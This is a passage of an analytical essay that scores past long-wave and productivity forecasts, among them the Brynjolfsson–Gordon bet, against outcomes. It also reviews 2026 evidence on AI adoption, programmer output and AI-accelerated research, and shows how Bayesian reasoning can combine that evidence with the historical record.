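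Health care did grow, from about 13 per cent of American output in 2000 to about 18 per cent in 2024. But an industry's share can rise because people get older or because its prices go up, and neither makes the rest of the economy more productive. Output per hour in American private business outside farming grew by 2.7 per cent a year from 2000 to 2007, and by 1.4 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2021). Productivity growth therefore roughly halved when Nefiodow's upswing should have been well under way.

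A defender could point to the vaccines and weight-loss drugs of the 2020s and say the wave is only late. Nefiodow never said how much growth health had to produce, so this defence is hard to refute.

### Perez's golden age

Perez published her book on great surges in 2002, soon after the dot-com crash. In her theory, deployment follows a crash, so she expected a golden age of information technology if governments and firms made the right reforms.

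The theory implies a rough date, although she didn't give one. The previous turning point was unusually long, lasting from the crash of 1929 to the end of the Second World War. A turning point of the same length that began with the crash of 2000 would have ended in 2016.

Productivity in American business grew by only 1.1 per cent a year from 2010 to 2019, less than in any other decade since the Second World War, according to the World Economic Forum's *Here's what US productivity growth looked like before and during the pandemic* (2022). The average from 1950 to 2009 was 2.5 per cent. A recession can't explain the weak growth, because the 2010s contained the longest economic expansion in American history.

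In a 2009 article, Perez revised the sequence, arguing that the dot-com crash and the 2008 financial crisis were two parts of one long bubble at the turn of the century. This put the end of installation about seven years later. The golden age still had not begun in the 2020s.

Her defenders can fairly say that she never promised a golden age, because it always depended on what governments did. But they could give the same reply however late the golden age came.

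### A recession in October 2017 and an upswing from 2018

Akaev and Korotayev (2016) gave unusually exact dates in *Global Economic Dynamics of the Forthcoming Years. A Forecast*. They expected a recession in the United States in late 2017, followed by a long upswing in the world economy from 2018. Korotayev had earlier searched for the long wave in world output with Tsirel.

They had ordinary reasons to expect a recession. Middle-length business cycles last 7 to 11 years, the last crisis had come in 2008, and companies in developing countries owed large debts in dollars while the dollar was rising. But the exact date came from a formula that Didier Sornette and Anders Johansen had developed for stock-market bubbles:

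p = A − m·(T − t)^α · {1 + C·cos[ω·ln(T − t) + φ]}

Here p is the share price at time t, T is the critical date, and the other letters are constants the forecaster adjusts to fit the data. As t approaches T, the price rises towards a maximum, A, and swings faster and faster around its trend. Akaev and Korotayev fitted the curve to the Dow Jones share index from spring 2009 to spring 2016. In their fit, each swing was about a third shorter than the one before, and the critical date was 19 October 2017.

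The fit gave little reason to trust that date. If α were exactly 1, the trend would be a straight line with no critical date. They estimated α at 0.95, so the date depended mainly on the swings, which were only about a tenth as large as the trend term. They also fitted a similar curve to the Dow since 1933, which gave a critical date of about 2046. They kept both dates and treated the second as a possible end of the coming upswing.

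The United States had no recession in 2017, and the Dow rose by about a quarter that year. The next recession began in 2020, with the pandemic.

How badly they missed depends on how confident they were, and their wording varies. They write in the abstract that the United States "could experience" a recession in the second half of 2017, but later call a crisis that autumn "likely". The United States had 11 recessions between 1946 and 2016, so the chance that one begins in any given half-year is about 8 per cent. Forecasting this base rate would have given a Brier score of 0.006, compared with 0.04 if "could" meant 20 per cent and 0.49 if "likely" meant 70 per cent.

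They based the upswing partly on a rule from the Japanese engineer Masaaki Hirooka, who found that a core technology takes 25 to 30 years to mature before products based on it spread widely. Electronics took 25 years, from the transistor in 1948 to chips in 1973. For nanotechnology, they started from a 1986 microscope that could show and move single atoms, and added 30 years. That gave 2016, after which large-scale use and faster growth would follow. Adding 25 years, as for electronics, would have given 2011.

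World growth has not sped up as they expected. It slowed in 2019, output shrank in the pandemic year of 2020, and after a rebound, growth was a little above 3 per cent in both 2023 and 2024. In their table, growth was between 3.1 and 3.4 per cent a year from 2012 to 2015, which they counted as part of the downswing. The upswing did not start when they forecast, but it still has years to appear, since they gave its end as 2040 in one place and 2050 in another.

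Korotayev soon published a different forecast with Leonid Grinin. In 2017 they expected sluggish growth to last another 5 to 10 years, until some time between 2022 and 2027. This fits the record better, although simply assuming that slow growth would continue would have done just as well. They dated the sixth wave from 2020 to the 2060s or 2070s, so its first years would overlap with the slump. They also expect a breakthrough in medical technology in the 2030s and 2040s. That forecast is still open, and it would be easier to score if they had defined "breakthrough".

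### David on computers

In 1990, David predicted that computers would take decades to raise productivity, if they raised it at all. Productivity growth had been weak for almost two decades by then, but it picked up fairly soon afterwards. American output per hour grew by 1.4 per cent a year from 1987 to 1990, by 2.2 per cent in the 1990s and by 2.7 per cent from 2000 to 2007, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Growth in total-factor productivity, the measure David mostly used, rose proportionally more, from 0.4 per cent to 1.0 and then 1.4 per cent. The boom began around 1995, only five years after his article but 24 years after the microprocessor, so "decades" was a reasonable description of the lag.

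David's forecast was much more accurate than extending the trend of the late 1980s would have been. But predicting that growth would return to its post-war average, now about 2.2 per cent a year, would also have worked well, and it would have required no knowledge of dynamos. David's success is therefore weak evidence that computers were following the same course as electricity.

The boom was also short. Productivity growth averaged more than 2.8 per cent a year in the decade to 2005 and then halved, according to *Understanding and addressing the modern productivity paradox*. If the faster pace had continued, American output at the end of 2019 would have been about $4.2 trillion higher. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, calls the boom the only burst of productivity growth since the 1970s. David's comparison with electricity explained why the gains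 were late but gave no reason to expect the boom to end after ten years.

### The Brynjolfsson–Gordon bet

Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the productivity J-curve, made a testable forecast from a similar argument. He bet that productivity in American private business outside farming would grow by more than 1.8 per cent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University who wrote *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, bet against him.

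They registered the wager on Long Bets, a website for long-term predictions, and its terms were public in *The coming productivity growth* (2021) by July of that year. The stake is $400, but Brynjolfsson calls it "more of a reputational bet" in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025).

Gordon pointed out that productivity had grown by only 1.1 per cent a year in the 2010s, so growth would have to rise by more than 60 per cent for Brynjolfsson to win. He expects AI to help, but not the way electricity or computers did. Smartphones and apps arrived during a long period of modest gains, and he considers them minor compared with replacing horses with trucks.

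Brynjolfsson argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, affecting almost every industry and also speeding up discovery. He expected the dip of the J-curve first, then a rise within the decade. He told Marketplace that electricity took about 30 years to deliver its full benefits, but that AI should be much faster because people can use it without special equipment or skills. If he wins, that would count against the view that AI must take as long as electricity did.

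Brynjolfsson is ahead. Productivity grew by 2.2 per cent a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bet starts one quarter later, which makes little difference to the average. If growth over the bet's own period is also 2.2 per cent a year, he will win if productivity grows by about 1.0 per cent a year from now until the end of 2029, and the pace of the 2010s would be just enough.

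Revisions could still narrow his lead. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its estimate for the current business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent, partly because it had overestimated how many hours people worked. In August the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the figure at 2.1 per cent. If the true rate so far is 2.0 per cent, he will need about 1.4 per cent a year from now on.

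In August 2026, 14 people on the forecasting website Metaculus together gave him a 66 per cent chance of winning, on the page *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*. That looks low given how little growth he needs, but growth over three years can easily fall below 1 per cent in a recession. The forecast's Brier score will be 0.12 if he wins and 0.44 if he loses.

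The bet is about productivity, so Brynjolfsson could win it for reasons unrelated to AI. Part of his early lead came from the pandemic. In 2020 output per hour rose by 2.5 per cent even though output fell by 4.2 per cent, because hours of work fell even more. Total-factor productivity fell by 1.7 per cent that year.

Economists at the Federal Reserve doubt that generative AI explains the later years either. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far, and that most of the recent improvement comes from things that happened before generative AI spread. Daniel Rock, who also worked on the J-curve, partly agrees. In *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, he attributes the gains to the machine learning of the 2010s and thinks generative AI is too new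 to show up in the figures. If he is right, the gains came about ten years after the breakthroughs in machine learning, a much shorter lag than electricity's.

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson claimed that the economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase", and put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 per cent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now puts it at 2.3 per cent. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* objects that spending on AI data centres may explain much of the output growth he cited, and notes that he co-founded a company that helps firms adopt AI. Frey cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of using workers and machines more intensively. On that measure, productivity grew by 0.2 per cent in the year to the end of 2025.

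### The record

The table gives each forecast with its window and what has happened so far.

| Forecast | Window | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel (1964): the post-war boom ends | 1965–1970 | World growth slowed after 1973 | Right, but about three years too early |
| Mensch (1975): two thirds of the half-century's basic innovations | Decade around 1989 | Several important innovations, but many more in other decades | Probable miss |
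| Forrester (1978): another depression | 1980s | Severe recession in 1981–82, then growth until 1990 | Miss |
| David (1990): computers pay off late | No date | Fast productivity growth from about 1995 to 2005 | Right about the event |
| Nefiodow (1996): a health-led upswing | From about 2000 | Health spending rose, but productivity growth slowed | Miss |
| Perez (2002): a golden age after the crash | No date | In the 2010s, the slowest productivity growth of any post-war decade | Not so far |
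| Akaev and Korotayev: American recession | Autumn 2017 | None until 2020 | Miss |
| Akaev and Korotayev: world upswing | From 2018 | Growth a little above 3 per cent, as before | Miss so far |
| Grinin and Korotayev: sluggish world growth | 2017 to 2022–2027 | Mostly slow growth | Right so far, but easy to predict |
| Grinin and Korotayev: medical breakthrough | 2030s and 2040s | – | Open |
| Brynjolfsson: productivity growth above 1.8 per cent a year | 2020–2029 | 2.2 per cent a year so far | Open, Brynjolfsson ahead |

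Mensch, Nefiodow, Perez, and Akaev and Korotayev predicted the start of a new long-wave upswing or the innovations that would lead to one. None of these four forecasts has come true as described. The two forecasts based on diffusion lags have done better, but David gave no date, and Brynjolfsson expected a shorter lag than history suggests.

### Hobsbawm's defence and selective memory

The British historian Eric Hobsbawm wrote in *Age of Extremes* (1994) that long waves had made good predictions possible, which is unusual in economics. He said this had convinced many historians and even some economists that "there is something in them, even if we don't know what". Mandel's forecast and Kondratiev's view that capitalism would recover from its slumps are good examples of such predictions.

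But a few good predictions prove little unless we also know how many were made. Suppose ten writers in 1964 had each picked a different five-year period in the next fifty years for the end of the boom. One of them would certainly have been right, and people would still be quoting that one today. The table has a similar problem because it includes only forecasts that became well known. A complete list of long-wave predictions might show a better or worse record.

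Forecasters also overstate their past successes. Akaev and Korotayev claim that they predicted the second wave of the financial crisis, on 3 August 2011, nine months ahead. But in the title of a 2010 paper, they and two colleagues predicted that a "gold bubble" would burst in April to June 2011. Akaev and Korotayev now say it burst in August, at least a month later than predicted, but don't mention the difference.

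When an upswing fails to arrive, forecasters usually predict it for a little later. Nefiodow expected the sixth wave around 2000, Akaev and Korotayev in 2018, and Grinin and Korotayev in 2020. These were mostly different people, so no one person moved the date from 2000 to 2020. Akaev had already given 2017 or 2018 in 2009, and he kept to it. But someone who reads only the latest forecast won't see that earlier ones have failed. Theodore Modis was more open about a similar problem, admitting that his 56-year wave no longer matched American energy use after 1990.

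A better defence is that conventional forecasters often miss too. Akaev and Korotayev reprinted the International Monetary Fund's forecasts that world growth would reach 4 per cent in both 2019 and 2020. Growth was below 3 per cent in 2019, and the pandemic followed in 2020. This is a good reason not to single out long-wave writers for being wrong about a particular year. Still, the Fund correctly expected the American economy to keep growing in 2017.

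### The wrong leading technology

Long-wave forecasters who looked beyond computers mostly expected something other than AI to lead the next wave. Nefiodow chose health, and Grinin and Korotayev chose medicine. Akaev and Korotayev chose a combination of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. They also mentioned a rival list that adds medicine, robotics and 3D printing to these four.

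These lists cover so much of modern technology that they would nearly always include the one that ends up mattering most. AI could fit under information technology or cognitive science, but that is weak evidence that the forecasts were correct. Akaev and Korotayev also calculated the start of their upswing from the history of nanotechnology, including the release of a microscope in 1986. That history would not be the reason for an AI boom in the 2030s.

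The money in the 2020s has gone mainly into AI. Carollo and colleagues describe a sharp rise in American spending on data centres and their chips. They expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity but are very unsure when.

Perez did better because she based her forecast on a technology that already existed. She claimed that forecasters can predict where a technology is heading once it has appeared, and that has held up well for chips and the internet. Forecasters who tried to name the next technology before it had proved itself had to guess, and the dates they calculated from that technology's history were no more reliable than the guess.

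## What direct measurements of AI's pace say

Forecasters who distrust the timetables of older technologies can measure AI itself. By 2026 they had figures on how many firms use it, what programmers produce with it and how much it helps with AI research. These figures bear on different events, since AI can spread to most firms without much economic effect, and it could speed up its own development long before most firms use it well. Much of the evidence on how much AI helps with research comes from companies that sell AI.

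### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of employers whether they have recently used AI. Until autumn 2025 it asked about use "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 4.6 per cent at the start of 2024 to 10 per cent in September 2025, according to EIG, an American think tank. In November the Bureau began asking about use in "any business function", which includes marketing and accounting, and 17.3 per cent said yes. The writer Dror Poleg, who charts the figures, shows a break between the two series because joining them would make adoption appear to have grown by almost three quarters in two months.

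On the new question, the share of firms using AI stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It rose among firms with at least 20 employees but hardly changed among smaller ones. In early May it was 19.8 per cent nationally, about 40 per cent in the information sector and about 14 per cent in retail, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, puts adoption around the turn of the year at 18 per cent of firms, but at 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees, since larger firms are more likely to use AI.

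Other surveys give much higher figures. The National Bureau of Economic Research published a survey of about 6,000 executives in four countries, which @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) summarises. In the United States, 78 per cent of the executives' firms used some kind of AI, compared with the Census figure of 18 per cent for roughly the same months. The executives could count any AI technology, while the Census asks only about the past two weeks and includes many very small firms. Both figures could be right, but a forecaster who counts from the date when "most firms use AI" would get very different results depending on the survey used.

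Neither figure measures how much a firm has changed. A firm counts as a user whether it has rebuilt its operations around AI or one employee writes adverts with it. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its training programme, and 86 per cent said they used AI, but only 15 per cent said they had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The answers are self-reported, and people who join such a programme are probably keener on new tools than most.

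Adoption seemed to stall in late 2025, though the later Census figures suggest that the stall was temporary, at least among larger firms. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated from the old Census question that the share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point, to 11 per cent. It also cited the economist Alex Bick and colleagues, who found that 12.1 per cent of working-age adults used generative AI at work every day in August 2024, and 12.6 per cent a year later. Although people tried AI faster than they had taken up personal computers, daily use at work barely grew in that year.

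Firms have been fairly good at predicting their own adoption of AI. At the start of 2025, about 9 per cent planned to use AI within six months, and roughly that share were using it by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The following winter, firms' plans implied that 22 per cent would be using it within six months. In early May, 19.8 per cent were, though some of the firms still had until July.

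These figures allow a rough comparison with electricity. If the share of firms using AI follows an S-curve that ends at 100 per cent, it would pass 50 per cent during 2029 at the pace of the old series, or in early 2030 at the pace of the new one. That would be five or six years after it stood at 4.6 per cent. Electric motors took about twenty years to go from under 5 per cent of factory power to half. But the motor figures measure how much of the work electricity did, while the Census Bureau counts any firm that uses AI. By that standard, a factory with one electric motor would have counted as electrified, and electricity would have seemed to spread much faster too.

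### More code, but not much more software

Programming offers the best evidence of AI's economic effect so far, because programmers leave detailed records of their work. In June 2025, *Global diffusion and impact of generative AI* (Daniotti et al., 2025) estimated that AI was writing 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States. It estimated that this had raised programmers' output, measured by their contributions to shared code, by only 3.6 per cent. Those figures predate the AI agents that can now carry out a whole programming task.

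*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one software company through the arrival of these agents. In June 2025 its technology chief told the engineers to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, the bundles of code changes that programmers submit for others to check. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. By April 2026, ten months later, each active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

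Some of that increase might have happened without AI. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate of the gain is 46 per cent. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, then kept rising with use. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not adopted yet, gave average gains after adoption of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. They think those methods underestimate a gain that grows over time. They also think the company is close to a best case, because it was so keen on AI.

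Even at this company, people could not check the extra code as fast as AI wrote it. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that software reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The company did not undo a larger share of its changes, but that measure misses many kinds of fault. Anthropic has described the same bottleneck in its own work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

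A pull request is also only an early step towards a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, matching each one who adopted AI with a similar developer from a year earlier. With every generation of tools combined, developers saved 180 per cent more code changes and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but released only 30 per cent more software.

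The public's use of new software has not risen. Apple's App Store was adding 30,000 to 50,000 apps a month until early 2025, and about 100,000 by April 2026, but each month's new apps received roughly the same total number of ratings in their first three months. During 2025 the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 per cent. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps mostly fail to reach users. This goes slightly too far, because if the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 per cent, a third more apps would still have found a small audience.

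Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a chain of stages, from lines of code to a release. Each stage combines the output of the stage before with human work, and neither can easily replace the other. With the values they fitted to early autocomplete tools, a standard formula for one stage is

output = (0.75·x^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Here x is the factor by which the input from the previous stage has grown, while human work at this stage stays the same. Output rises by 53 per cent if x is 3, and by only 59 per cent if x is infinite. There are five such stages between a line of code and a release, so an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by about 9 per cent.

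Agents that work alongside a developer raised releases by 20 per cent, probably because they help with later stages as well as with writing code. As AI takes over more stages, a limit calculated from today's tools will stop applying. The study also leaves out software that firms write for their own use, and it has barely a year of data on agents, so some of their effect may not have appeared yet.

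### Practice or better models?

AI resembles electricity if these gains grow because people practise and firms reorganise, and is more like steam if they grow because the models improve.

He and colleagues found that each developer's gain grew with use, but they couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of the better models released in the same months. Demirer and colleagues have better evidence. Among people who took up Anthropic's programming agent within three weeks of its release, the gain fell, levelled off, and then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5. Early users of an autocomplete tool showed no such rise while its model stayed the same. This suggests that better models mattered more than practice.

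But old software also seems to limit the gains from AI, much as old factories limited the gains from electricity. At the company in He and colleagues' study, adopting AI raised output by about 44 per cent in collections of code started since 2022. In older ones the estimate was 12 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance. The newer code also uses more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. Still, however good the models get, a firm with twenty years of old software may gain little from AI until it replaces that software.

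### What executives have seen and expect

In the four-country survey, 89 per cent of executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years. Sixty per cent expected it to have no effect over the three years from 2026 to 2028. The average expected productivity gain across all the executives was 1.4 per cent over that period. The American average was 2.3 per cent, or about 0.8 percentage points a year.

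An extra 0.8 points a year would be large by the standards of economic statistics. American productivity has grown by about 2.2 per cent a year since 2019, mostly for reasons other than generative AI. But the extra growth would still fall far short of transformative AI, which Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal define by growth at three to five times its historical average. The executives surveyed may also not be good judges, because they used AI for about an hour and a half a week on average, and 28 per cent never used it.

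### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. METR found a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes this result and METR's remark that the result was near the limit of what METR's current tasks could measure.

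That limit makes the trend hard to extend. If the model's true horizon were 64 hours, two doublings above the published figure, any date calculated from the published figure would be too late by two doubling times. Other tests have the same problem. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI system can reproduce the results of published research, scores rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later, after which the test could no longer register any improvement.

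Evidence from inside AI companies has no such ceiling, but most of it is self-reported. Cunningham and colleagues collect several examples:

| Measure | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up from using Claude | About 4 times | Anthropic staff's own estimates |
| Speed-up from using AI | 1.4 to 2 times | Technical workers' own estimates, in a METR survey |
| Code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times as much in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
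| Choosing the better next step in research | Claude beat the human 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models | Anthropic |
| Share of research computing spent on running coding AI | 100 times larger after six months | OpenAI |

The eightfold rise in code is less impressive next to the GitHub data. Demirer and colleagues found that agents raised the lines of code developers changed by 741 per cent, also about eightfold, but releases by 20 per cent. Anthropic's engineers may turn more of their code into progress than the average GitHub user does, but we can't tell from a count of lines.

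From the fourfold speed-up, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index makes research 9 per cent more productive, which is below their 15 per cent threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and a 9 per cent gain compounded over 16 points is roughly a fourfold increase. Reaching the threshold would have required a speed-up of about tenfold. With the lower figures from METR's survey, the gain would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

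But an average over 16 points could obscure a recent change. If the first eight points made research only 10 per cent faster in total, each of the last eight must have made it more than 17 per cent faster to reach a fourfold speed-up, and progress would already have passed the threshold. This split is hypothetical but plausible, because a trial in early 2025 found that experienced programmers worked 19 per cent more slowly with AI.

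The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI software becomes three times as efficient each year, but they also list Anson Ho's estimate of ten times. If Ho's figure were used and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would fall from 15 to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. If research effort has been growing faster than they assume, though, the threshold is higher. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), call their own calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is most useful for showing what AI companies would need to publish, such as how much of their research spending goes on running AI models, since nobody outside the companies has good figures for that.

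### Forecasts of different events

Forecasts based on current evidence and expert judgement differ widely, partly because they are about different things.

| Forecaster | Event | Period | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic | An AI system could build its own successor without help | By the end of 2028 | 60% |
| Experts in a 2025 METR survey | Growth in effective computing power triples | By 2029 | 20% |
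| Superforecasters in the same survey | The same | By 2029 | 8% |
| American executives | AI raises their firms' productivity | 2026–2028 | 2.3% in total |
| American workers | The same | 2026–2028 | 0.9% in total |

Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well in forecasting contests. Effective computing power is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so it rises when companies buy chips or find better methods.

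In principle all three forecasts could be right, because Clark's is about what an AI system will be able to do, the survey's is about the pace of progress, and the executives' is about an economic effect. An AI system might be able to build its successor but have to wait for chips to test its ideas, so that the pace of progress did not triple, and most firms might still be learning to use earlier systems. Even so, it would be odd to give a system that can build its successor a 60 per cent chance and a tripling of the pace only 8 per cent without expecting a severe bottleneck. Some of the gap may come from timing, since Clark wrote in May 2026, nine months after METR published its survey. Clark also works for a company that would benefit if people believed him.

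The survey's question will be the easiest to score. If growth in effective computing power triples by 2029, the experts' Brier score will be 0.64 and the superforecasters' 0.85. If it doesn't, the scores will be 0.04 and 0.006. Clark's forecast has a date and a probability, but people could still disagree about whether an AI system "could" build a successor, especially if no company lets one try.

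None of these forecasts gives a date for transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense. Davidson's median date of 2043 is for AGI, so a forecaster would have to add the time between AGI's arrival and its effect on the economy.

### Combining current evidence with the historical record

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between history and measurement. Bayes' rule gives a way to combine them:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the event is coming

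If technological revolutions arrive at random, once every fifty years on average, the chance of a new one starting in the next decade is 18 per cent. That is odds of 18 to 82, or 0.22. If the recent advances in programming and research are five times as likely when a revolution is about to start as when one isn't, the odds rise to 1.10, which is a probability of 52 per cent.

The factor of five is a guess. One person might say there was a 50 per cent chance of seeing such advances by 2026 if a revolution was near, and a 10 per cent chance if it wasn't, which gives a factor of five. Another might point out that AI researchers have made impressive advances before without transforming the economy, and raise the second figure to 40 per cent. The factor then falls to 1.25 and the probability to 22 per cent. Their probabilities would differ by 30 percentage points even if they agreed on every measurement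 in this section.

The table shows the result for a range of factors. The outer columns use the lowest and highest rates that fit Perez's four gaps between revolutions.

| Factor | Starting from 5% | Starting from 18% | Starting from 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 10% | 21% |
| 1 | 5% | 18% | 35% |
| 2 | 10% | 31% | 52% |
| 5 | 21% | 52% | 73% |
| 20 | 51% | 81% | 92% |

If the starting figure is fixed at 18 per cent, the final estimate depends almost entirely on the factor. The starting figure also matters, particularly if the event being forecast changes. The 18 per cent is for a revolution like those on Perez's list. For a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, simply counting two events since 9000 BC gave 0.2 per cent a decade, which a factor of five raises only to 1 per cent. Davidson's weighting, which counts modern years more heavily, gave up to 7 per cent,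 which the same factor raises to about 27 per cent.

A forecaster can also easily count the same evidence more than once. METR's time horizons, the extra code at Anthropic and the staff's estimates of their own speed all reflect how good AI has become at programming. Someone who treated them as three independent pieces of evidence, each with a factor of five, would multiply the odds by 125 and get a probability of 96 per cent. If they are one piece of evidence, the probability is still 52 per cent.

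Flat use of new apps and the executives' reports of no effect are evidence against a revolution being near, though both are also common early in one. If they are half as likely when a revolution is near as when one is not, the combined factor falls from 5 to 2.5 and the probability from 52 to 35 per cent.

People who disagree about the factor could settle part of their disagreement before the next results come in. For instance, they could each write down how likely the use of new apps is to double by 2028 if a revolution is near, and how likely if it isn't. If they all wrote 40 and 10 per cent, respectively, they would have to multiply their odds that a revolution is near by four if use doubled, and by two thirds if it didn't.
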